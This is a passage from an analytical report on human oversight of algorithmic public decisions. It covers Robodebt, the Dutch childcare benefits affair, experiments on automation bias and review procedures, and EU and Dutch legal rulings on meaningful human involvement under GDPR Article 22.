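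### Deciding and supervising

Baum and Laux call a person who must sign off on a decision "constitutive" of it and a person who can only step in to veto it "corrective". They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone in the corrective position who is also systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce its risks substantially.

On this definition, a caseworker who must approve every refusal is constitutive, meaning part of the process that needs overseeing, so the approval alone does not make the caseworker an overseer. Baum and Laux apply this to EU law. On their reading, the test in the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a person was present in the chain of decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective supervision. Someone outside the chain who is ready to intervene may protect people better than someone inside it who approves everything.

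The definition shouldn't lead an agency to neglect its caseworkers, because Reviewer C is constitutive and still clears most of the wrongly flagged claimants. But a supervisor who compares results across many files is much more likely than a caseworker to notice the kind of discrimination that the recruiters and bank staff in the European Commission's experiment let through.

The same person can hold both positions, and a small office may have no alternative. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding independent people at other levels, some to look for patterns across decisions and others to check that the system complies with the law. They also suggest showing caseworkers where an independent benchmark differs from their judgment. Baum and Laux base these proposals on a conceptual analysis and have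 not yet shown in an experiment that the added layers catch more errors.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, is often described as a case where human review was missing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that a compliance officer had previously investigated each suspected overpayment. Officers checked about 20,000 files a year, according to official findings reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) on the law blog barnoldlaw.

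The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The annual total is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. The person therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income.

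In the online phase, which started in 2016, staff generally did not see such a debt before it went out. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). One lawyer told the trade publication IDM that the report's key message was basically that there should have been a human in the loop (*Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

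A human reviewer alone would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt's unlawful debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of income averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. An official who carefully checked that the software had averaged the income correctly would still have approved an unlawful debt. To correct the error, the official would have needed payslips or an employer's records, and the freedom to reject the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that the calculation had not changed from the older system, but that the information going into it was "qualitatively different".

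The scheme's later history supports this. BTW Media describes a manual programme in 2015, then the online phase, then later versions with more staff involvement. The Australian Government's response to the commission lists 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017, 681,292 in the next programme and 247,459 in the one that began in October 2018. About four-fifths of these reviews came after the phase that the commission criticised for having no meaningful human intervention. These figures are for reviews, not wrongful debts. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA.

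The unlawful method caused the failure, and the lack of review let it spread. Compliance officers could investigate only so many people in a year, a limit of the kind Crootof and colleagues call friction. When the department automated their work, it removed a source of evidence and that limit on the damage.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowance in advance and reclaimed it from parents who could not prove they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why an application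 had scored highly. They could read the parent's documents but could not tell that nationality had contributed to the score.

Much of the worst harm began with fraud investigations into childminding agencies rather than with a score. Investigators who suspected an agency treated its customers as suspects too, and the authority stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined one such case, involving 232 families. The authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the cost could lose the allowance for the entire year. An official who noticed that this was out of all proportion to the mistake believed the law left no choice.

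The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair called its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed a law with little room for individual circumstances, and the courts had upheld the strict reading for years. The highest of those courts, the Council of State, changed its position in October 2019.

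The Dutch failure combined poor review, an unlawful indicator in the model and a policy that was harsh even when officials applied it as instructed. A better-informed reviewer might have cleared more of the parents with high scores, but would still have had to take a year's allowance from a parent with one missing receipt.

Both scandals support Green's advice to examine the tool and the policy before asking who will review the results. They offer less support for his claim that the promise of human review leads people to accept bad tools. Robodebt's designers removed the reviewer, and the strict Dutch policy got its authority from the law and the courts rather than from a promise that officials would correct a model.

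### Could better procedures rescue human review?

People who want to improve human review can point out that the Dutch officials did not know why they had received a file, and that nobody had to look for payslips in Robodebt's online phase. On this view, the research shows that people fail when an agency gives them a score without further support. Results were better where workers had their own sources of information, as in Allegheny County and the later child-protection trial. This is a reason to give reviewers what they need before giving up on them.

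Green calls this an open empirical question. He thinks some improvement is likely and lists methods worth testing, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation and requiring a supervisor to approve overrides. But he gives three reasons to doubt that these methods will solve the problem.

One objection to relying on a human reviewer is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those people to check them. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This objection is serious if the reviewer sees only what the algorithm saw, but much weaker if the reviewer can get more information, for example by telephoning the claimant.

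He also thinks lawmakers want two incompatible things, consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the person, without saying how much of each they want. A process rule could at least narrow this conflict by listing the considerations that justify departing from the algorithm's recommendation. Virginia's legislature, for example, could have told judges whether a young offender's age should outweigh a high risk score.

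Finally, even perfect review would not justify a tool with an unjust purpose, and might make such a tool harder to oppose. This is a reason to ask about a tool's purpose first, but it does not count against better procedures for tools whose purpose is just.

### Binns and Huq on human decisions

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends human judgment on grounds of individual justice, the idea that officials should decide each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. This defence does not depend on accuracy. However many facts a predictive model uses, it treats everyone with the same recorded facts alike, whereas a human can recognise that something matters even if nobody thought to record it. A parent who missed a payment because of a death in the family needs someone who can see why that matters, and a more accurate fraud score would not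 meet that need.

Green accepts much of this. He cites Binns on the need for ethical and contextual judgment in some decisions, which is one reason his scheme has people decide alone when discretion is essential and the algorithm is weak. They differ more over the remedy, since Binns's argument supports putting a person in the loop, whereas Green would first ask whether the algorithm should be used in such a decision.

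Individual justice can also conflict with treating like cases alike, as Binns recognises. An official who makes exceptions may make them for people whose stories sound familiar. Such selective adherence would mean that a safeguard meant to protect individuals favours some groups.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and wider social effects. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Human reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's, and an algorithm often learns its biases from earlier human decisions. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court.

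This argument has merit. Someone wrongly held in jail has little reason to care whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm. A right to a human decision could protect such judges from comparison with a more accurate algorithm, and use up money that the court could better spend on data and testing.

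But good calibration does not settle what an agency should do with a score. In the invented benefits agency, 80 of the 170 flagged claims, or 47%, are improper. A tool that gave each flagged claim a 47% chance of being improper would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but if the agency refused them all, it would wrongly refuse 90 people. Somebody has to decide whether a 47% chance is enough to refuse a claim, and somebody has to find out which claims are proper. Huq's right would improve the score, but a claimant would still need a way to raise facts that the score leaves out.

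### The case against prior approval

Institutional oversight has critics too. Approval takes time, and while a council debates a bail tool, judges go on making decisions without it, some of them worse than the tool's would be. An agency with little money might also abandon a useful tool because it cannot afford two rounds of experiments. Green replies in part by limiting the procedure to high-stakes uses. He also points out that an agency can reform its decisions in other ways while it waits. Neither reply does much to answer the objection if the tool is the best improvement available.

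Approval could also become a formality. An agency might produce a long report that few people read, and benefit claimants and defendants are among the people least able to attend a council meeting or answer a technical consultation. The agency could then point to the approval whenever someone complained, as Green says agencies now point to the human reviewer. He acknowledges that getting the public properly involved in such decisions is still an open problem.

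Robodebt received a form of approval when the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, but this happened largely out of public view. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned the year before that income averaging did not fit the legislation. Green's procedure would have required the department to publish its method, and a welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem with averaging from a single worked example. Publishing a method may therefore matter more than voting on it.

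A single approval also cannot settle how staff will use a tool years later. Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions when the law changed, then gradually returned to their old habits. Green asks agencies to monitor how their staff use an algorithm after adoption, but he has the public decide before the tool goes into use. He does not say when the agency would have to seek approval again.

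## 2021 onwards: tests of procedures for using a recommendation

Green left the question of whether better procedures could fix human review to future experiments. Researchers have since tested some of the steps that he and others proposed, mostly on online volunteers and radiologists, though few of the tests involved officials. Radiologists are reasonable stand-ins for caseworkers because they also work through a queue of files and judge whether each one shows a problem.

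Most of these steps are meant to help people catch more of an algorithm's errors. But they can also lead people to reject more of the algorithm's correct outputs, so a fair test has to count both.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A judgment-first procedure is meant to prevent anchoring. Caseworkers write down their own decision, such as "pay this claim", before they see the algorithm's flag, so they can compare the two.

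*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this procedure alongside two others. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer the question themselves first, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick acceptance of the suggestion.

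| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. The overall share of right answers hardly changed, and the figures imply that it fell from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right.

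The three forcing designs had similar results, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgment works better than a half-minute delay. Participants found these designs more complex to use. On a stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement, the only clear gain was among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the judgment-first procedure on its own, with professionals doing work close to their daily jobs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

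The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so the researchers could measure the flag's effect by comparing findings just below and just above that threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%.

The weaker pull helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Among findings on which experts seldom disagree, the judgment-first group was right in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. Where the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. If these differences were exact, the judgment-first procedure would improve accuracy only when

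4w > 2(1 − w)

where w is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. That means more than a third of them. The AI in this study was wrong about 6% of the time, and the judgment-first group was slightly less accurate overall (90% against 91%). In the invented benefits agency 53% of the flags are wrong, so the procedure would look much more attractive there. But the differences are small for a study of 19 people, and one-third is too uncertain a figure to write into a rule.

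The extra step did not slow the radiologists down; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The greater drawback was that those who had committed to a diagnosis hardly ever changed it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and about 95% of their initial disagreements with the AI remained. They also rated the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A rule could require a second look at every disagreement, but neither experiment tested that.

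Earlier experiments on laypeople also found little effect on accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen that found marginal gains and one of their own that found no detectable difference. The case for regulating the order of steps therefore rests partly on the record the procedure leaves, which an auditor can use even if the decisions are no better. The Dutch data regulator has also given advice on the order of steps.

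### Explaining the output

An explanation could help a reviewer notice an algorithm's bad reasoning, but only if the reviewer studies the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom do this and instead take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In their experiment, explanations failed to protect people from wrong suggestions. It is unknown whether the explanations made people's decisions worse, because no group saw the suggestions without them.

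*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) did include that comparison. Some clinicians saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw either a map of the image areas it was based on or a set of retrieved example images. When the AI was wrong, all the groups did about equally badly. Clinicians working without AI also did badly on these cases, probably because the X-rays that mislead an AI are often hard for doctors too. Explaining the AI's reasoning would not make those X-rays easier to read. In general, radiologists benefited from AI assistance, especially with the retrieved examples.

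Officials took part in at least one test, the Dutch police experiment. Explanations did not increase the officers' trust in the system. Apart from helping officials catch errors, explanations may still matter to a claimant who wants to challenge a decision.

### How a recommendation changes what an official fears

Explanations and judgment-first procedures both address what officials believe. But an official may follow a recommendation even when they think it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this problem formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

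In their main example a judge must either release or detain a defendant. Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. A judge who cares only about these costs releases the defendant if

P(misconduct) ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the judge suffers after releasing someone against a recommendation to detain and being proved wrong. It might come from an audit, a public outcry or the judge's own regret. When the algorithm recommends detention, the condition becomes

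P(misconduct) ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose c₁ is 1, c₂ is 3 and Δ is 2. The judge would release anyone with a risk of up to 25%, but the fear of blame lowers that limit to about 17%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20% therefore stays in jail. Better information would not solve this problem, which arises even when the judge has taken account of everything the recommendation reveals about that risk.

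Another of their examples shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Each defendant has two risk factors, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, and will offend if they add up to 1 or more. The judge sees one number and the algorithm uses the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge working alone releases defendants whose visible number is at most one half, and is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention whenever its own number is above one half. A judge who uses this advice well releases defendants whose visible number is at most three quarters when the advice is to release, and at most one quarter when it is to detain. The error rate falls to 12.5%. If the judge is too afraid to ever release someone against the advice, the error rate is 18.75%, which is only half the improvement. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings a recommendation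 makes decisions worse than they would be without one.

They suggest that the algorithm should less often issue the recommendation that people are afraid to contradict, and should return "don't know" or no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it lets officials use their own knowledge without having to contradict the algorithm.

This part of their work is theoretical and uses no data on officials. It fits what Albright found in Kentucky, where a recommendation to release seems to have protected lenient judges from blame. It also suggests that auditing only overrides can backfire as a safeguard, because it raises Δ and gives staff another reason to agree with the tool.

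### Showing a probability or proposing an action

Officials might find it easier to depart from the probability of an outcome than from a proposed action, because a probability leaves the choice of action open. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that the difference may be small in practice, since a doctor can easily read a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test.

Albright's estimates suggest that Kentucky's recommendation to release defendants without money bail changed judges' decisions beyond the effect of the risk label, but the estimates do not show whether it made those decisions more accurate.

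*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared ways of showing an AI's probability assessment to online participants judging whether statements were true or false. Participants did better when they saw the assessment than when they did not. It made no detectable difference whether the assessment was an exact probability or one of only three possible values.

They also cite work by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people made better decisions when given a recommended action than when given a full probability. Those people had no information that the AI lacked. Caseworkers who can telephone a claimant may learn something the AI does not know, and a probability lets them judge how strong that new information must be to change the decision, so the evidence does not favour one format for every office.

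### Giving each case to the person or the machine

A more radical possibility is to stop combining human and AI judgments. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, came to this conclusion after an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also received an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions did not use the history. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

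The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own. Yet on average the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could add to the AI's predictions. Bonuses for accuracy did not detectably change these effects.

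In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists read each case without AI before reading it with AI. The researchers found no evidence that this order affected accuracy, which is another reason not to expect too much from a judgment-first procedure.

Two mistakes explain the lack of improvement. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers describe how the radiologists updated their estimates with the equation

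final log-odds = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the difference between its log-odds and those of the average patient. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance at 30%. The equation gives a final estimate of about 40%. If the AI had noticed only the shadow that the radiologist had already seen, the estimate should have stayed at 30%, and a radiologist who used the equation would have counted the shadow twice. A caseworker could make the same mistake by treating a fraud score as new evidence when it is based on a missing payslip that the caseworker has already noticed.

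Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, a system should usually assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For a finding called airspace opacity, the AI should read nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

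The fact-checking study gives a simple rule for whether the AI or a person should decide. If a well-calibrated AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, its more likely answer will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide if this exceeds V(x), the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. For example, if the AI is 90% sure and people who see that figure are right 80% of the time, the AI should decide. If the AI is 55% sure and people are right 70% of the time, a person should.

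When the researchers tried this division on new statements, it worked about as well whether or not people saw the AI's assessment of the cases left to them. The participants had under-used the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The original experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division would still leave some statements to people but would be negligibly more accurate than full automation.

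A public authority cannot simply copy this arrangement. Any cases it left to the algorithm would be solely automated decisions, and in the EU an automatic refusal generally needs a law that permits it. An agency could automate only favourable decisions, as the invented benefits agency does with its 830 unflagged claims, and have caseworkers assess the rest without seeing the score. A rule that compares error rates also leaves out the reasons other than accuracy for having a person decide.

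The child-protection trial also gives reason for caution about separating people from algorithms. *Better Together?* reports that, across the trial's 4,681 cases, giving workers access to a score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the score turned their attention to other information that complemented it. In the researchers' simulations, workers and the algorithm together did better than automation. These workers had much more to look into than a radiologist with one image, and they discussed their cases with colleagues.

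### Reasons for agreeing as well as departing

If officials must explain only their overrides, as at the Home Office, agreeing with a recommendation is less work than overriding it. Requiring reasons for either choice removes this difference and makes it harder to approve a file without opening it. Reasons for overrides are still worth having, because unexplained overrides would hide patterns like the one *Man and Machine* reports in criminal sentencing, where race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

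Research has found that people who must account for their decisions have less automation bias, which gives some indirect support for asking for both. But that research concerns accountability in general, and a text box is a weak form of accountability, like the two-word reasons that Kentucky accepted from its judges.

Reviewer C, the caseworker who reads every file in the benefits agency, overturns 62 of the 170 flags. A duty to explain every decision would therefore require 170 explanations, instead of 62 for the overturned flags alone. A busy caseworker would probably paste the same sentence into each explanation, so the form should ask for something specific to the file, such as the document that confirms the flag.

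### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how disagreements between them are resolved. Suppose two caseworkers like Reviewer C assess each flag independently, and each overturns 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones.

| Rule for overturning a flag | Proper claims refused | Improper claims released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 36 | 8 |
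| Either of two reviewers can overturn it | 14 | 15 |
| Both reviewers must agree to overturn it | 58 | 1 |

Under the last rule, caseworkers would correct 32 wrong flags instead of 54. Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides has a similar structure, because two people must agree before a claimant benefits.

The figures also hold only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both see the same recommendation. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with one another more than those who first made a provisional diagnosis (0.55 against 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). McLaughlin and Spiess also cite an experiment in which overreliance on AI made people's opinions more alike and group decisions worse. A second reviewer who sees neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision should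 therefore be more useful, but adding one roughly doubles the cost of staff time.

### Training and feedback

The radiology experiment suggests that training could help a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more cases if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information. They did not test whether training can teach radiologists to do this. In some of the research that Green reviewed, automation bias persisted after training, and Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which steps built into the decision process worked better than teaching people about bias.

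Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, ran three pilots of moral training exercises in 2024 with staff at a company, AI researchers and students. Participants considered a possible use of AI, wrote down the risk that worried them most and a recommendation, and then listened to one another's answers without commenting. The pilots were meant to show whether such exercises are practical and engaging, and did not measure whether participants later caught more errors.

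Many offices find it hard to give officials feedback because nobody learns what would have happened under a different decision, such as how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. When Green and Chen told online participants the outcome after each prediction, the participants still could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy.

Experience can also be misleading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied hospital radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or become less careful in checking the scans. Even follow-up scans give ambiguous feedback. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot,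 according to both the radiologist and the AI, which could mean that the diagnosis was mistaken or that the clot had gone.

### Limits on caseload

Limiting caseloads gives reviewers time to look beyond the recommendation. If a caseworker spends three minutes on each of the benefits agency's 170 flags, the work takes eight and a half hours. At fifteen minutes each, it takes more than a working week. The agency would then have to hire more staff, flag fewer claims or make claimants wait longer.

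Research on time pressure supports the idea, since people rely more on software when they are rushed. The lung-scan study is less clear. While rejections of the AI's positive findings were falling, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' mortality did not change. This is some evidence that a heavier load does not always do harm. But mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic errors. The researchers also only observed the workload as it grew, and did not assign lighter loads to some radiologists for comparison. Even with a lighter load, people may not use the extra time to read.

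### Planted test cases

An agency can check whether its reviewers catch errors by putting recommendations that it knows to be wrong into their queue. Suppose a conscientious reviewer catches each planted error with probability 0.3. The chance that this reviewer misses all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. A reviewer who approves everything is certain to miss all ten, so ten straight misses suggest token review.

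A reviewer who misses all ten errors may still be conscientious. The 3% is the chance that a conscientious reviewer misses all ten, but the share of conscientious reviewers among those who do so also depends on how common token reviewers, who approve everything, are. If one reviewer in ten is a token reviewer and the rest catch 30% of errors, about 80% of those who miss all ten are token reviewers. If only one in a hundred is, the figure is about 26%. An agency should therefore check a reviewer's other files before acting on the result.

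The calculation also assumes that the ten cases are independent. If they all contain the same subtle flaw, a reviewer who misses it once may miss it every time, and the chance of missing all ten could be as high as 70%. The test is therefore better if each case contains a different kind of error.

Planted errors must also be realistic. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI that answers questions from a database. Fixed-rule checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks that used an AI's judgment stopped 70–90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the AI's own wrong answers. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they too could find invented mistakes easier to spot than real ones.

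A test made up only of errors would reward reviewers who overturn recommendations at random. Reviewer B, who does this to 20% of flags, has an 89% chance of overturning at least one of ten planted errors. The agency should therefore also include recommendations that it knows to be right, and ask the reviewer what was wrong with each recommendation they rejected. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used a similar safeguard when 20 people reviewed an AI's data analysis containing eight planted defects. A defect counted as caught only if the participant identified it in their own words. Three of the eight could be found only by checking a claim against the evidence, which a token reviewer skips.

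Allegheny County ran a version of this test by accident when a fault gave its child-welfare screeners wrong scores. An agency that runs the test deliberately should use invented or closed cases, so that no real claimant loses money when a reviewer fails it.

### The evidence for each step

The steps at the bottom of this table have only indirect support, from related findings rather than comparisons of people working with and without each step.

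| Step | Strength of evidence | Main finding | Main cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the output | Tested on officials (Dutch police) | Did not increase trust; intuition still guided officers | False reassurance |
| Give a risk level without a proposed action | Tested on officials (Kentucky judges, before and after a change in the law) | Adding a proposed action changed decisions; effect on accuracy unknown | A high score may still imply an action |
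| Test reviewers with known errors | Tested on officials by accident (Allegheny County) | Screeners resisted wrong scores more than correct ones | Unrealistic errors give misleading results |
| Record a judgment first | Tested only elsewhere (online volunteers, veterinary radiologists) | Less reliance on wrong outputs, little or no overall gain in accuracy | People rarely reconsider |
| Assign each case to a person or a machine | Tested only elsewhere (radiologists, online volunteers) | Often as good as or better than combining them | Creates solely automated decisions |
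| Give feedback on outcomes | Tested only elsewhere (online volunteers) | People still misjudged the algorithm's accuracy | Many outcomes remain unknown |
| Train reviewers | Indirect, with small pilots of one method | Bias can persist after training | Staff time |
| Require reasons for agreement | Indirect | Accountability reduces automation bias | Stock phrases |
| Add a second reviewer | Indirect | Seeing the same output makes reviewers more alike | Doubles staff time |
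| Limit caseload | Indirect | Time pressure increases reliance on software | More staff or longer waits |

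## 2023 onwards: courts and data regulators define meaningful human involvement

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. The 2018 guidelines on the GDPR required more than a token gesture but did not specify most of the procedure. Since 2023, judges in Luxembourg and Amsterdam and data regulators in the Netherlands and the UK have added detail. Most of that detail is in regulators' advice, which does not bind the courts.

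### SCHUFA: a score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In the case before the court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

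*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dutch public bodies, divides the test into three parts. There must be a decision, which the court interpreted broadly enough to include a calculated score. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether it has such effects depends on how far the score determines what the bank does.

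The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a bank employee's involvement could take that refusal outside Article 22. The applicant might then get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

So having a person at the end of a process no longer keeps every earlier step outside Article 22. But the court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it draws strongly on it. The rate of agreement is a poor guide. In the invented benefits agency, Reviewer A follows all 170 flags, while Reviewer C, who reads each file, follows 108. Reviewer A clearly draws strongly on the flags and Reviewer C probably doesn't. But if 98% of the flags were right, a careful reviewer would also follow nearly all of them. To distinguish that reviewer from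 Reviewer A, a court would need evidence of what each had read and considered before agreeing.

### Dutch tax returns

The case raised the question of whether the Dutch tax authority's system for selecting income tax returns counted as automated decision-making. The authority's computers run every return through a set of selection rules. If no rule applies, the computer issues the tax assessment by itself; otherwise the return can go to an official. A rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. In March 2024 the government's lawyers thought this kind of selection probably did count as automated decision-making, in which case it might need a specific law.

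The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that many of the rules involve profiling, and that this affects everyone who files a return, because an agency that labels 1% of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk. It also agreed that selecting a return is a "decision" in the broad sense of Article 22. But it thought that an ordinary check does not usually affect anyone significantly. In its view, people who file a return must expect questions, and a greater chance that an official finds a real mistake is not in itself a significant effect.

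The authority distinguished three situations:

| What happens | Does Article 22 prohibit it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule applies and the computer issues the assessment | No, although the assessment is solely automated | The amount comes from the taxpayer's figures and other known facts, not from the profile, and general administrative law provides safeguards |
| A rule applies and an official checks the return | No | The official finds out whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer |
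| The selection has further effects, such as a full check every year or a risk label that other agencies receive | Possibly | These effects can be significant and can occur before any official has considered them |

General administrative law matters here because the Dutch act implementing the GDPR has a flaw. The act lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rely on profiling, but leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The authority considered this invalid under EU law because the safeguards are supposed to bind the body that would write them.

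Agencies may use risk selection without a specific law, in the authority's view, if they meet five conditions:

- They investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
- The selection has no other significant effects that follow automatically, for example because the agency stores or shares the result.
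- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the agency announces its decision.

Human involvement is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. If the computer's selection in effect determines who gets a home visit, and the official does not know how the rule works, the decision is still solely automated even though a person carries out the visit.

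Some Dutch legal scholars disagreed with this reading of SCHUFA, as Drouen and colleagues report. Çapkurt objected that the authority had emphasised what the official knows about the profiling, while the EU court had emphasised how far the profile influences what the official does. These can differ, because an inspector may be able to explain a rule perfectly and still follow it every time. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani thought the case law gave most support to treating the selection as an automated decision in its own right whenever it significantly affects someone, whatever an official does afterwards.

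The authority replied that it had been answering a question about tax assessments, not writing a commentary on SCHUFA. The Dutch cabinet adopted the authority's advice and told public bodies to apply the conditions.

### How Dutch agencies applied the advice

Drouen and colleagues then asked public bodies what they were doing. Of the 50 that answered, 22% said they used automated risk selection and 10% did not know whether they did. The researchers also held group interviews at eleven bodies, several of which were still drawing up a list of their tools. They did not observe officials at work, so their findings show how agencies describe human involvement, not how well it works.

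Nearly all the agencies said that a person was involved, but officials had very different amounts of information. Only some knew the decision tree behind a selection. An interviewee at one agency admitted that its staff got no explanation of what the system had done, which fell just short of the authority's standard. Another agency deliberately hides the score and does not tell its advisers whether a customer is on their list because of the algorithm or by chance, so that they start the conversation without prejudice.

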